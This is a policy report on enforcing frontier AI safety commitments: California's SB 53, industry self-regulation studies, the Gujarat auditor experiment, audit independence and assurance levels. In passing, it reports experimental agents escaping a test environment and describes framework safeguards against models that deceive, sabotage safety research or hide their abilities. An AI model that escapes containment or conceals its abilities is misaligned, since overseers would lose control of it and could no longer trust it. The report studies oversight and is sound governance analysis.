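A developer that makes a voluntary safety promise doesn't know how legislators, customers and the press would react if it broke that promise, and might fear the worst. A statute with a maximum fine replaces some of that fear with a known figure. California's SB 53 sets the maximum at $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for a developer at the law's $500 million threshold. If managers concluded that this was all they stood to lose, the fine might weaken their commitment, as the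 Haifa result suggests. They would probably be wrong, however. A parent who paid 10 shekels owed nothing more, whereas a developer that breaks its safety framework may also face a public lawsuit, further investigations and a stricter law.

The laboratory result carries over to AI where a customer relies on the law and stops asking questions. This resembles the fallback effect, in which legal protection makes people less careful about whom they trust. But weak law helped in the experiment because first players could refuse a contract, and someone living near a power grid that a misused model might attack never had that choice. This person also can't easily tell a careful developer from a careless one, which is the condition under which the theory itself counts against weak enforcement.

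A penalty risks backfiring when it is large enough to change how people understand their obligations but too small to deter them. Neither experiment suggests that firm, well-enforced penalties backfire. Under strong enforcement, students kept 86 percent of their contracts.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry has tried making detailed promises with almost no enforcement. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent by 1990. The public blamed the whole industry, so no company could repair its reputation alone. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices, and made it a condition of membership.

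The codes specified what kinds of programme companies should run but not how much pollution they should cut. Members assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check it. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and a board member described the approach as gentle persuasion without tough enforcement behind it.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used federal data on toxic emissions to test whether members kept the spirit of the promise. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, then estimated the normal emissions for a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry. A facility that emitted more than this estimate counted as dirty for its type. This method keeps a large sulphuric acid plant from looking worse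 than a small perfume factory just because of its size or what it makes.

Larger, better-known and more polluting firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Members then improved more slowly than non-members relative to their branch of the industry. Total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and progress sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped mostly by directing public attention to the firms that hadn't joined. Membership may also have protected firms after an accident, because they could point to the code as proof of their good intentions.

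The finding that membership slowed improvement is uncertain. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, to remove lasting differences between firms, the effect was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make their emissions look higher. The safer conclusion is that the programme did not make members improve faster than other firms.

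King and Lenox draw a contrast with the association of American nuclear plant operators, which could take its findings to a federal regulator, and propose that self-regulation needs sanctions from "informed outsiders". Their data cannot test this, because no group of chemical firms made the same promises with sanctions attached. The case does, however, undermine the assumption that there was a strong voluntary effort for a law to crowd out.

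### Inspectors help, threats may not

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, come closer to testing the law's effect. They followed American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which of those that had committed to police themselves later improved their compliance.

Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Inspecting competitors could matter because a firm worries less about spending money on compliance when its rivals have to do the same.

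However, facilities that committed without a specific threat of sanctions were more likely to follow through than those that committed under one. This fits crowding out, but also a simpler explanation, that reluctant firms commit only when threatened and then do as little as they can. Facilities with a poor compliance record were also significantly less likely to keep their promises, so self-regulation worked worst where the public most needed it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary deterrence.

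In Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else*, an article on the research, a commentator named Salzman points to plentiful evidence that heavy penalties improve compliance. The result is compatible with that evidence because the research concerns a narrower question, whether a firm carries out a promise to police itself. On that question, regulators' attention mattered more than their threats. Short adds that activists can supply some of that attention.

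Inspection and voluntary commitment seem to complement each other, while a threat at the moment of commitment may partly substitute for the firm's own motives. Unfortunately, SB 53 threatens large developers with a penalty if they don't publish a safety framework, while California has no programme of routine inspections to check whether they follow it.

### What companies did with promises to the White House

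Before SB 53, the closest the United States had to a common standard was a set of eight commitments that AI companies made to the White House, beginning in July 2023. They included testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. Sixteen companies eventually signed. No law required them to comply, but officials had asked for the commitments and would probably remember them.

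In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, and all scored at least 60 percent. The average across all sixteen companies was only a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, with eleven companies scoring zero.

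OpenAI's score of 83 percent is based on what it disclosed publicly, so it does not measure the share of promises the company kept. A company may get some credit for publishing a reassuring description of how it protects its model weights, but it gets none for protecting them well without saying so. Wang and colleagues say it remains highly uncertain what companies actually did. They attribute much of this uncertainty to the commitments themselves, which were often too vague to show what would count as compliance, and nobody set up a way to monitor the companies or inform the public.

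The difference between visible and real compliance can persist under a law too. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a company that sells an AI system to a customer who would find it hard to switch. The seller produces exactly the documentation the buyer's rules require. It reduces the actual danger only as far as it expects someone to find evidence against it, because the penalty depends on evidence. In the paper's worked example, the chance of harm falls from 60 percent without any precautions to 37 percent when switching is hard and there are no independent audits, to 27 percent when switching is easier, and to zero when there are strong independent audits as well. The penalty for proven failures is the same in all three cases.

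These numbers come from values that Burnat and Davidson chose for illustration. Their model also assumes that someone other than the developer decides how much documentation is enough, whereas under SB 53 the developer largely decides that itself.

### A rule the developer writes for itself

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. It also forbids misleading statements about compliance, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer must review its framework every year. It may change the framework at any time, but must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

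When breaking a promise has worse consequences, a developer may keep its promises better, or it may write vaguer ones that are harder to break. Which effect is larger depends partly on how often a developer that is trying to comply will be found in breach anyway.

In the earlier example, outsiders discover a skipped safeguard with probability 0.2. Suppose only 40 percent of those discoveries count as a breach when the wording is vague. A developer that writes vaguely and skips the safeguard is then penalised with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. A developer that writes precisely and means to comply will sometimes miss a deadline or botch a test.

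| What the developer does | Chance of a penalty | Expected cost added by a new legal penalty of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes vaguely and skips the safeguard | 0.08 | 4 |
| Writes precisely and tries to comply, in a field where honest slips are rare | 0.02 | 1 |
| Writes precisely and tries to comply, in a field where honest slips are common | 0.12 | 6 |

If developers rarely break commitments through honest mistakes, the law encourages them to make clear promises and keep them. If such mistakes are common, the law encourages vague promises instead, and larger penalties strengthen that incentive. The second case is a serious possibility because frontier AI is a young field in which developers often misjudge their own models. Legislators could respond by treating mistakes leniently when a company reports them promptly, or by requiring commitments to include a minimum level of detail.

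Companies have another reason to say little about safety. In its suit over the Hugging Face attack, California cites OpenAI's general safety statements as evidence of deception, so a company's promise can be used against it in court even if it never appears in a framework.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of the law came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework calls for special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards.

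OpenAI said the safeguards were unnecessary and did not claim to have used them. It interpreted the framework as requiring them only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report published with the model.

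Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text was unambiguous and that OpenAI should have followed its plan or changed it before the release. The Midas Project also doubted the factual claim, because an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already led international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It relies on substitute measures and the judgement of its experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

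Nolan adds that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nobody outside the company can say with confidence whether it broke the law. In the notation used earlier, the Midas Project raised q, the chance that somebody notices a possible breach, almost to certainty. The dispute was about p, the chance that people who know the facts agree that it was a breach. A ruling on what the disputed wording means would have raised p, but a larger fine would not have.

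OpenAI adopted the framework in April 2025, and California did not enact SB 53 until that September, so the case doesn't show that law leads companies to make vague promises. OpenAI wrote the unclear rule when breaking it carried no specific legal penalty. The law later gave people a reason to argue about the rule in public, and gave OpenAI a reason to explain which reading it meant. Because that clarification came out with the model, it did little to constrain that release, but it may constrain the company's next one.

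Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. A developer can adopt whatever plan it likes and revise it as needed, as long as it follows the current version and is honest about it. This flexibility is also the best reason to take the second prediction seriously, because a company can change a rule that has become inconvenient and still obey the law.

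### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Later the same month Anthropic did change one. Version 3 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, removed the unilateral promise to pause.

Anthropic argued mainly that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the stricter safeguards were very hard for one company to achieve alone. It offered regular public reports on the risks of its models in place of the pause.

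The argument has some force, because one company's pause does little to protect the public if a rival releases an equally dangerous model a month later. But Anthropic knew about competition when it made the promise, and the promise was valuable mainly because it would bind the company when competition made it painful to keep. It isn't much of a guarantee if the company can withdraw it at that point, and SB 53 would not have prevented the withdrawal.

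### Law or competition?

Competition seems to explain Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause better than SB 53 does, although the law had been in force for less than two months and the company's lawyers may have disliked a pledge that a court could enforce. Before SB 53 became law, OpenAI's framework of April 2025 already allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Meta and Google DeepMind have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

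The kind of promise Anthropic dropped is more informative. A legal penalty makes every checkable promise riskier, including easy ones such as publishing a report by a certain date, while competition mostly threatens promises that could delay a release. Anthropic gave up a promise that could delay a release and added some easy, checkable ones. One would expect this from a company worried about its rivals rather than one worried mainly about the attorney general, which would have been wary of both kinds.

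The law may still be partly to blame, because companies can see a statute coming, and European rules were on the way well before California acted. A developer can also retreat less visibly by keeping one document for legal compliance and another for its ambitions. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI likewise answered the Midas Project's September 2026 complaint by pointing to its Preparedness Framework, although the complaint was about another document. Separating the documents may just be a harmless way to keep them organized. It may also let a company keep making impressive promises while limiting its legal exposure to modest ones, in which case the law would neither strengthen nor destroy the impressive promises.

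### What a comparison of the texts would show

Public evidence could settle much of this, because developers have published successive versions of their frameworks since 2023 and SB 53 now requires large developers to explain material changes. A researcher could split each version into individual promises and remove the dates and company names. Two readers working separately would then record, for each promise, what triggers it, what the company must do and by when, which exceptions apply, and whether an outsider could recognise a breach. How often the readers disagreed about what a promise required would be a measure of vagueness.

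If SB 53 changed developers' promises, the change should appear around September 2025, when California enacted the law, or January 2026, when it took effect. It should be larger among developers above the revenue threshold than among those below it, and should affect promises that are easy to keep as well as demanding ones. If competition is responsible, demanding promises should weaken in both groups, most sharply soon after a rival's release. The readers would have to score compliance documents and voluntary policies separately, because otherwise a company could appear to have become more precise when it had only moved its boldest language elsewhere. With so few developers, the comparison could not be exact, but a marked difference between easy and demanding promises would be hard to dismiss.

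Researchers should also count how many promises developers keep, as well as what proportion. Suppose a developer made 40 checkable promises before the law and kept 60 percent of them, then made 20 afterwards and kept 90 percent. Its rate has improved, but the number of promises it keeps has fallen from 24 to 18. The students in Bohnet and colleagues' experiment showed the same pattern under weak enforcement, when they kept a larger share of far fewer contracts. Because some promises matter much more than others, the count would need weights, and the people setting them should agree on them before seeing which promises survived.

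## Can auditors chosen and paid by developers be trusted?

Outsiders can count the promises in a developer's safety framework, but checking how many the developer keeps requires inside access. In most industries, the company being checked chooses and pays its auditor, and can replace it the next year. The auditor may therefore lose a client for reporting problems, while a reputation for leniency may attract several more.

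Auditors also have a reason to be honest, because one caught filing a false report may lose its whole business. Suppose each client is worth 1 in future profit. An honest adverse report loses that client for certain. A false favourable report keeps the client, but if somebody rechecks the work, the auditor loses all N of its clients. If b is the chance of a recheck, honesty pays when

b × N ≥ 1.

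An auditor with ten clients will tell the truth if the chance of a recheck is at least 10 percent, but an auditor with two clients needs a chance of at least 50 percent. This is a problem in frontier AI, where there are few potential clients. If being strict with one client also drives away others, the auditor has even less incentive to be honest. But if the client cannot dismiss the auditor, the auditor loses no business by reporting honestly, and even a small chance of a recheck is enough.

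### Two years of factory audits in Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provided a test of whether a different arrangement makes auditors more honest. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant hired an audit firm, which was supposed to visit in three seasons of the year and measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports. Despite these safeguards, plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

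In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment they ran with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities to new rules. These plants had to accept an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Technicians from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fund tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

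Late in the second year, the technicians also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the technicians | 56% | 62% |
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

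The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about four fifths. Assuming auditors never reported a compliant reading as non-compliant, about 66 percent of the readings they called compliant under the old rules were truly compliant, compared with 92 percent under the new rules.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and they reported more violations at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Better auditors volunteering for the reformed system therefore cannot explain the difference.

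About six months after the last audit visits, the plants under the new rules also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants.

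The regulator's habits probably explain why. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70 percent of cases. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so in less than 10 percent. The worst polluters therefore had much more to fear from an honest audit than plants slightly over the limit did.

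### Which parts needed the regulator

The experiment tested the four changes only as a package, so it cannot show how much random assignment achieved on its own. Two results hint at the effects of the other changes. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors whose work had recently been rechecked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, apparently because they realised that their work there might be checked too.

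Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings auditors business, and the threat of rechecks has to outweigh that incentive. If nobody rechecks, auditors can accept a higher fee and keep auditing as they did before. If this argument is right, the parts are complements in the strict sense used in this report, but confirming that would require additional groups of plants with only some of the changes.

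Much of the package did not need a government. The researchers drew the lots and raised the money, and the colleges repeated the measurements. A group of AI developers could set up something similar among themselves. The regulator provided compulsion. It notified each plant of the new rules, which did not let the plant hold out for a friendlier auditor, and it could punish the pollution that an honest audit revealed. Even so, between 26 and 36 percent of the plants in each group submitted no audit in a given year. Some had closed or did not qualify, and others chose to risk a penalty.

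The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that auditors and the technicians checking them might eventually collude. They estimate, very tentatively, that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300.

### Four levels of assurance

The safety of an AI company is harder to check than a factory's wastewater, which anyone with the right instruments can measure again a week later. Even a perfectly independent auditor may see too little of the company to judge its safety. Brundage and colleagues therefore include deep, secure access to non-public information in their definition of an audit.

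They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can give a misleading picture of the company that made it. Developers keep many versions of their models, including research models and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An accurate, favourable audit of ChatGPT in June 2026 might still have missed the weaknesses in the test environment that OpenAI's experimental agents escaped from in July.

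Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how far to rely on an audit. Their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it cannot rule out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months. Auditors query several versions of one system, with its safety filters on or off, and read some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
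| 2. Moderate | Months. Auditors also get a partial view of the models' internal workings, samples of training logs, records of decisions and staff interviews | Negligence, selective reporting of good results, and broken policies in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years. Auditors have full access to every model, continuous monitoring and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
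| 4. Very high | Continuous. Several independent teams verify the computing hardware and make unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought the second could be achieved by mid-2026. The third might follow in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, but only with heavy investment.

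Auditors at the first two levels assume that the developer is not trying to deceive them. Their audits can still catch honest mistakes. A second-level auditor who looked at how OpenAI supervised its tests, for example, might have noticed that the monitoring was weaker than the company believed. But these audits offer little to someone who suspects a developer of lying. The public also needs to know an audit's level as well as its result, because a company could advertise that it had "passed an audit" without mentioning that the auditor took its statements largely at face value.

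### Contracts over access and publication

At the start of 2026, most outside evaluators were still some way from even the first level. They generally had the same access as an ordinary user. Those who tested a model before release rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days. Some found that a developer had replaced or updated the model during a test. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

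A confidential contract with the developer usually determines which models an evaluator may test, for how long, and what it may publish. Companies have often refused to guarantee that they won't train on an evaluator's test questions, even though a model that has seen the questions can do better the next time without being any safer. An evaluator that embarrasses a developer also may not get access to the developer's next model.

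Developers who control publication can mislead the public even if every auditor is honest. Suppose auditors complete ten audits and find serious problems in four. If the developers block three of those four reports, the public sees seven audits and one failure. The failure rate appears to be 14 percent when it is 40 percent. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker that shows each company's lead auditor and most recent conclusions. If the tracker also listed every audit on the day it began, readers would notice the three missing reports.

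Some findings have to stay confidential. Under one proposal, the developer's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. METR has already done something similar, by reading the unredacted version of a safety document and telling the public whether the redactions were reasonable. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the developer, as financial auditors do.

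Common terms for evaluations would make it harder for developers to shop around for an undemanding evaluator. In December 2025, METR and seven other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum, whose first standard, AEF-1, covers conflicts of interest, limits on access and constraints on publication. Under the standard, payment must not depend on the results, and evaluators should choose their own methods. OpenAI has published excerpts from the agreements it uses for testing before release. Such a standard helps most if the leading evaluators all refuse to work without it, since a developer can otherwise hire one that doesn't require it.

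### Other ways to pay

Philanthropists and the developers themselves now provide most of the money for outside assessment. Brundage and colleagues list four alternatives: a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the whole industry, payment by business customers in high-stakes sectors, and payment by insurers, who would want an accurate estimate of the risk. They do not choose between them, because there is little evidence on how well each works, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026 towards replacing the current funding. Their third level already requires the money to come from someone other than the developer.

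Even a $1 million audit is cheap by the industry's standards, so a small levy could pay for much more auditing than happens now.

Paying auditors from a central fund may achieve little if developers still choose them, because a developer can reward leniency with next year's contract. Duflo and colleagues make this point about Gujarat, where they expected that plants would still look for a favourable auditor if auditors were paid centrally but not randomly assigned.

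Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI developers than for textile plants, because few organisations have the skills to audit them. Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at 21 to 50 people and that of Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, at 15 to 20. Many experts also own shares in the companies they would examine. An auditor needs time to learn a developer's systems, so assigning a new one each year would waste effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for complicated clients. A public body could, for example, choose at random among qualified auditors with no conflict of interest and appoint one for a fixed term of three years. The developer could neither end nor renew the appointment, so it could offer a lenient auditor little except a bribe or a later job.

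### The White House accord

The most immediate plans let developers choose their own auditors. Under the voluntary accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, each company sets up internal controls, has an internal team check them, brings in an external auditor or evaluator, and appoints an independent board committee to see that the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but National Law Review points out that it sets no auditor qualifications, independence standards or testing methods, and does not require anyone to publish the results.

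The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some in early December, according to *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance. Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

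These steps come in an awkward order, since a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check. Even a first-level audit usually takes several weeks, so the board committee may also have little or nothing from the auditor to discuss at its first meeting. The deadlines will show whether the companies are willing to hire auditors, but by February outsiders may know very little about what the auditors have found.

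### California's registered auditors

California has begun to regulate auditors. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813. From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells a "covered" audit to register with a state agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to Mondaq, a registered auditor may not review its own earlier work or take on a client if an outside interest would probably impair its judgement. It also may not assign anyone to an audit who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the client for the subject of that audit. The auditor must report the limits of the audit and whether the client followed its own safety standards, and must keep the records for at least ten years. Such a report could show whether a developer had kept to its framework under SB 53.

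SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier in which the agency can designate an auditor as an independent verification organisation if the auditor has shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets such a verifier accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. Each verifier must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding, but it need not include its findings about any particular company.

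Neither law requires developers to have an audit, but SB 813 gives them a reason to want one. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also count against a developer, for example if the auditor had warned of the fault that caused the harm. But if courts give credit for an audit without asking how thorough it was, developers will want the easiest audit that qualifies.

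The table compares these two routes with Gujarat's system before and after the reform.

| | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who accredits? | Who sees the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer | The developer, presumably, since it does the hiring | Nobody | The board committee, with no duty to publish |
| California | The developer, if it wants an audit | Usually the developer, at a fee that cannot depend on the result | The state | The developer, with no duty under SB 813 to publish |
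| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | The regulator | The plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat, new rules | A random draw | A central fund | The regulator | The plant and the regulator |

California's rules closely resemble Gujarat's old ones, which produced many false reports. Under both, auditors must be certified, face limits on conflicts of interest and can lose their credentials, but the client chooses and pays them. SB 813 requires the agency to set up procedures for suspending verifiers that misrepresent their findings or lack independence. But it does not require anyone to repeat a sample of their work, and without that the agency may seldom learn whom to suspend. The old Gujarat system was also stronger in one respect, because it required plants to submit an audit, while California's rules don't require one from developers.

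This comparison may be too harsh. Gujarat's auditors were small firms selling a cheap, standardised product, while organisations such as METR have public reputations to protect. The state's rules are also unfinished. An executive order of 18 September moved the deadline for the verifier criteria from January 2028 to May 2027, and the agency could include rechecks in those criteria. The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November on stationing verifiers inside frontier companies and having them check safety frameworks and risk assessments. On-site verifiers could provide something closer to the third assurance level, although a developer that still chose its verifier would keep much of its influence.

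### Regulatory markets

The theory behind licensed verifiers comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, co-author of the Californian interview study described earlier, who calls the idea regulatory markets. Under ordinary regulation, officials write detailed rules and inspect companies themselves. In a regulatory market, the government sets a goal, such as keeping the risk of a certain kind of disaster below a set level, and licenses private organisations to work out how to achieve it. Every developer must hire one of these organisations but may choose which. The organisations compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government supervises them instead of supervising each developer in detail.

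This division of labour is attractive because private organisations can afford AI experts' salaries and can change their methods faster than a legislature can change a law. Brundage and colleagues also favour private auditors under public oversight. SB 813 adopts only part of the theory. It provides for approved verifiers, but developers don't have to hire one, and the state has not set an acceptable level of risk.

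Critics worry that verifiers would compete to be lenient. A developer that can choose among licensed verifiers may pick the one that asks the fewest questions, and the others may then relax their standards to win business. In theory, the government prevents this by withdrawing the licence of any verifier whose clients miss the target, but it can only do so if it knows that they missed it.

Some disasters are too rare for the government to judge verifiers by waiting for one to happen. Suppose the target is a disaster risk of 0.1 percent a year for each developer, and a lenient verifier lets it rise to 1 percent at each of its three clients. The combined risk is about 3 percent a year, so it would take about 33 years on average for a disaster to expose the verifier. The government would have to rely on near misses and repeated tests instead. Under the multitask theory, verifiers might concentrate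 on these easily measured parts of the job and neglect the rest.

Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and staff would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. No auditor would depend heavily on one client. Other industries often consider dependence a danger when one client provides 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. Staying below that level would be difficult in AI auditing, because an auditor that earned equal fees from six developers and nothing elsewhere would get 17 percent from each. A new oversight body, similar to the one for American financial auditors, would inspect the auditors and could revoke their credentials. It might have a second auditor with the same access repeat an audit.

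Rechecking is probably the most important of these. Gujarat already had certificates, limits on repeated audits and severe penalties on paper. The new rules added a serious chance that somebody would measure again. A second audit of an AI developer would cost far more than a second water sample, and two honest experts might disagree about a company's safety culture. But they should usually agree on whether the company ran a particular test, what the test found and whether a release followed the safety framework. An oversight body could start by rechecking a random sample of such facts.

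### Do audits need the law to make reputation work?

The Gujarat results are direct evidence about audits and law, but not about reputation. The auditors' reports went to a regulator that could close a plant, and the dirtiest plants, which had most reason to fear closure, made nearly all the cuts in pollution. Nobody tested whether showing the reports to customers or neighbours would have had the same effect. The earlier finding that investors hardly react to harm to third parties is a reason to doubt that it would.

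Voluntary audits can help a careful developer prove that it deserves its reputation. If most of its rivals had credible audits, a developer that refused one would also look suspicious to buyers who cared about safety. Audits have these effects only if they are hard for careless developers to pass. When developers can choose lenient auditors and suppress bad reports, a careless developer can get a favourable report too, so buyers learn almost nothing from it.

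Audits therefore probably need some legal backing if reputation is to restrain the developers that most need restraint. The necessary powers are fairly modest. The law would have to make every large developer accept an audit, stop it from dismissing an auditor over an unwelcome finding, and guarantee publication of a fair summary. Someone would also have to recheck a sample of the auditors' work. Officials would not have to judge for themselves how safe a model is, and large fines would be unnecessary if customers, staff or investors responded to the published summary. For harms that these groups ignore, an honest report would still need a legal penalty behind it, as it did in Gujarat.

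The best argument against imposing a legal duty now is the shortage of auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff between them, and warn that demand beyond their capacity would encourage hurried, poor work. The shortage is a reason to begin with a few of the largest developers and the first or second assurance level. It is a weaker reason to let developers choose their auditors, since assigning auditors at random would not require more of them.

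### What to look for in the first reports

The first audits under the accord could provide useful evidence even without legal backing. Each published summary should list the auditor, who paid, the fee and the assurance level. It should also list the systems and questions the audit left out, and any access the developer refused. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether an audit that found no problems was thorough or narrow. Each summary should also include an expiry date for its conclusions, since developers may change a model or its safeguards within weeks.

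If the auditors are doing their job, some of the early reports should contain bad news. If each of the six companies has an even chance of having a serious weakness that a competent auditor would find, the chance that six honest audits would all come back clean is less than 2 percent. Six clean reports could mean that the auditors were lenient, but they could also mean that the companies are better than assumed or fixed their faults before publication. Auditors can still describe faults that have been fixed, and a report that did so would be more believable than one that found nothing.

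Readers should also be suspicious of results that cluster just inside a limit. In Gujarat, 73 percent of the soot and dust readings that auditors reported under the old rules fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while only 19 percent of the technicians' readings did. If developers' test scores repeatedly fell just short of the level at which a safety framework demands stricter safeguards, a second team should rerun the tests. The comparison would be most informative if the same auditor worked for some developers that had chosen it and others that had not, because a difference in its reports could then show the effect of being chosen.

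## How frontier AI assurance compares with other high-risk work

An audit of a frontier developer can cover a test score, the locks on a server room, a log of a model's actions and a board decision. These subjects differ about as much as restaurant kitchens and factory chimneys do, so a single kind of enforcement is unlikely to suit them all. The six-feature checklist, drawn earlier from theories that match enforcement to the task, helps show where each subject is weakly protected.

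### Five tasks and what each one lacks

The answers in this table are judgements about a typical leading developer.

| | Testing for dangerous capabilities before release | Securing model weights | Supervising models in training and internal use | Reporting incidents | Deciding whether to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable results | Partly, since a test can reveal an ability but not rule one out | Poorly, since a theft may go unnoticed | Partly, for failures that monitors catch | Poorly, since nobody can count unreported incidents | Poorly, since nobody sees what a pause prevented |
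| Observable process | Yes, with access to the model | Mostly | Yes, in logs the company holds | Partly | Partly, in internal records |
| Who bears the harm | Customers and outsiders | Mostly outsiders | Mostly outsiders | Outsiders, and developers who miss the lesson | Outsiders if work continues, the company if it stops |
| Reversibility | Partly, if the company can withdraw the model | No | Sometimes | Partly, if the report comes early | A pause is reversible, but a disaster may not be |
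| Repetition | High, because evaluators want the next contract | Low, because outsiders buy nothing | High with staff, low with outsiders | High with regulators | High with rivals |
| Speed of change | Fast | Moderate | Fast | Slow | Fast |
| Mechanisms now used | Company tests, some outside evaluators, EU duties | Company security teams, commercial certificates, EU duties | Automated monitors, company reviews, a few outside assessors | Legal duties in California and the EU, the press | Executives and board committees |
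| Missing or weak | Guaranteed access and rechecks | Independent attempts to break in | Clear legal reach and outside inspection | Protection for reports of near misses | An outsider able to order a stop in time |

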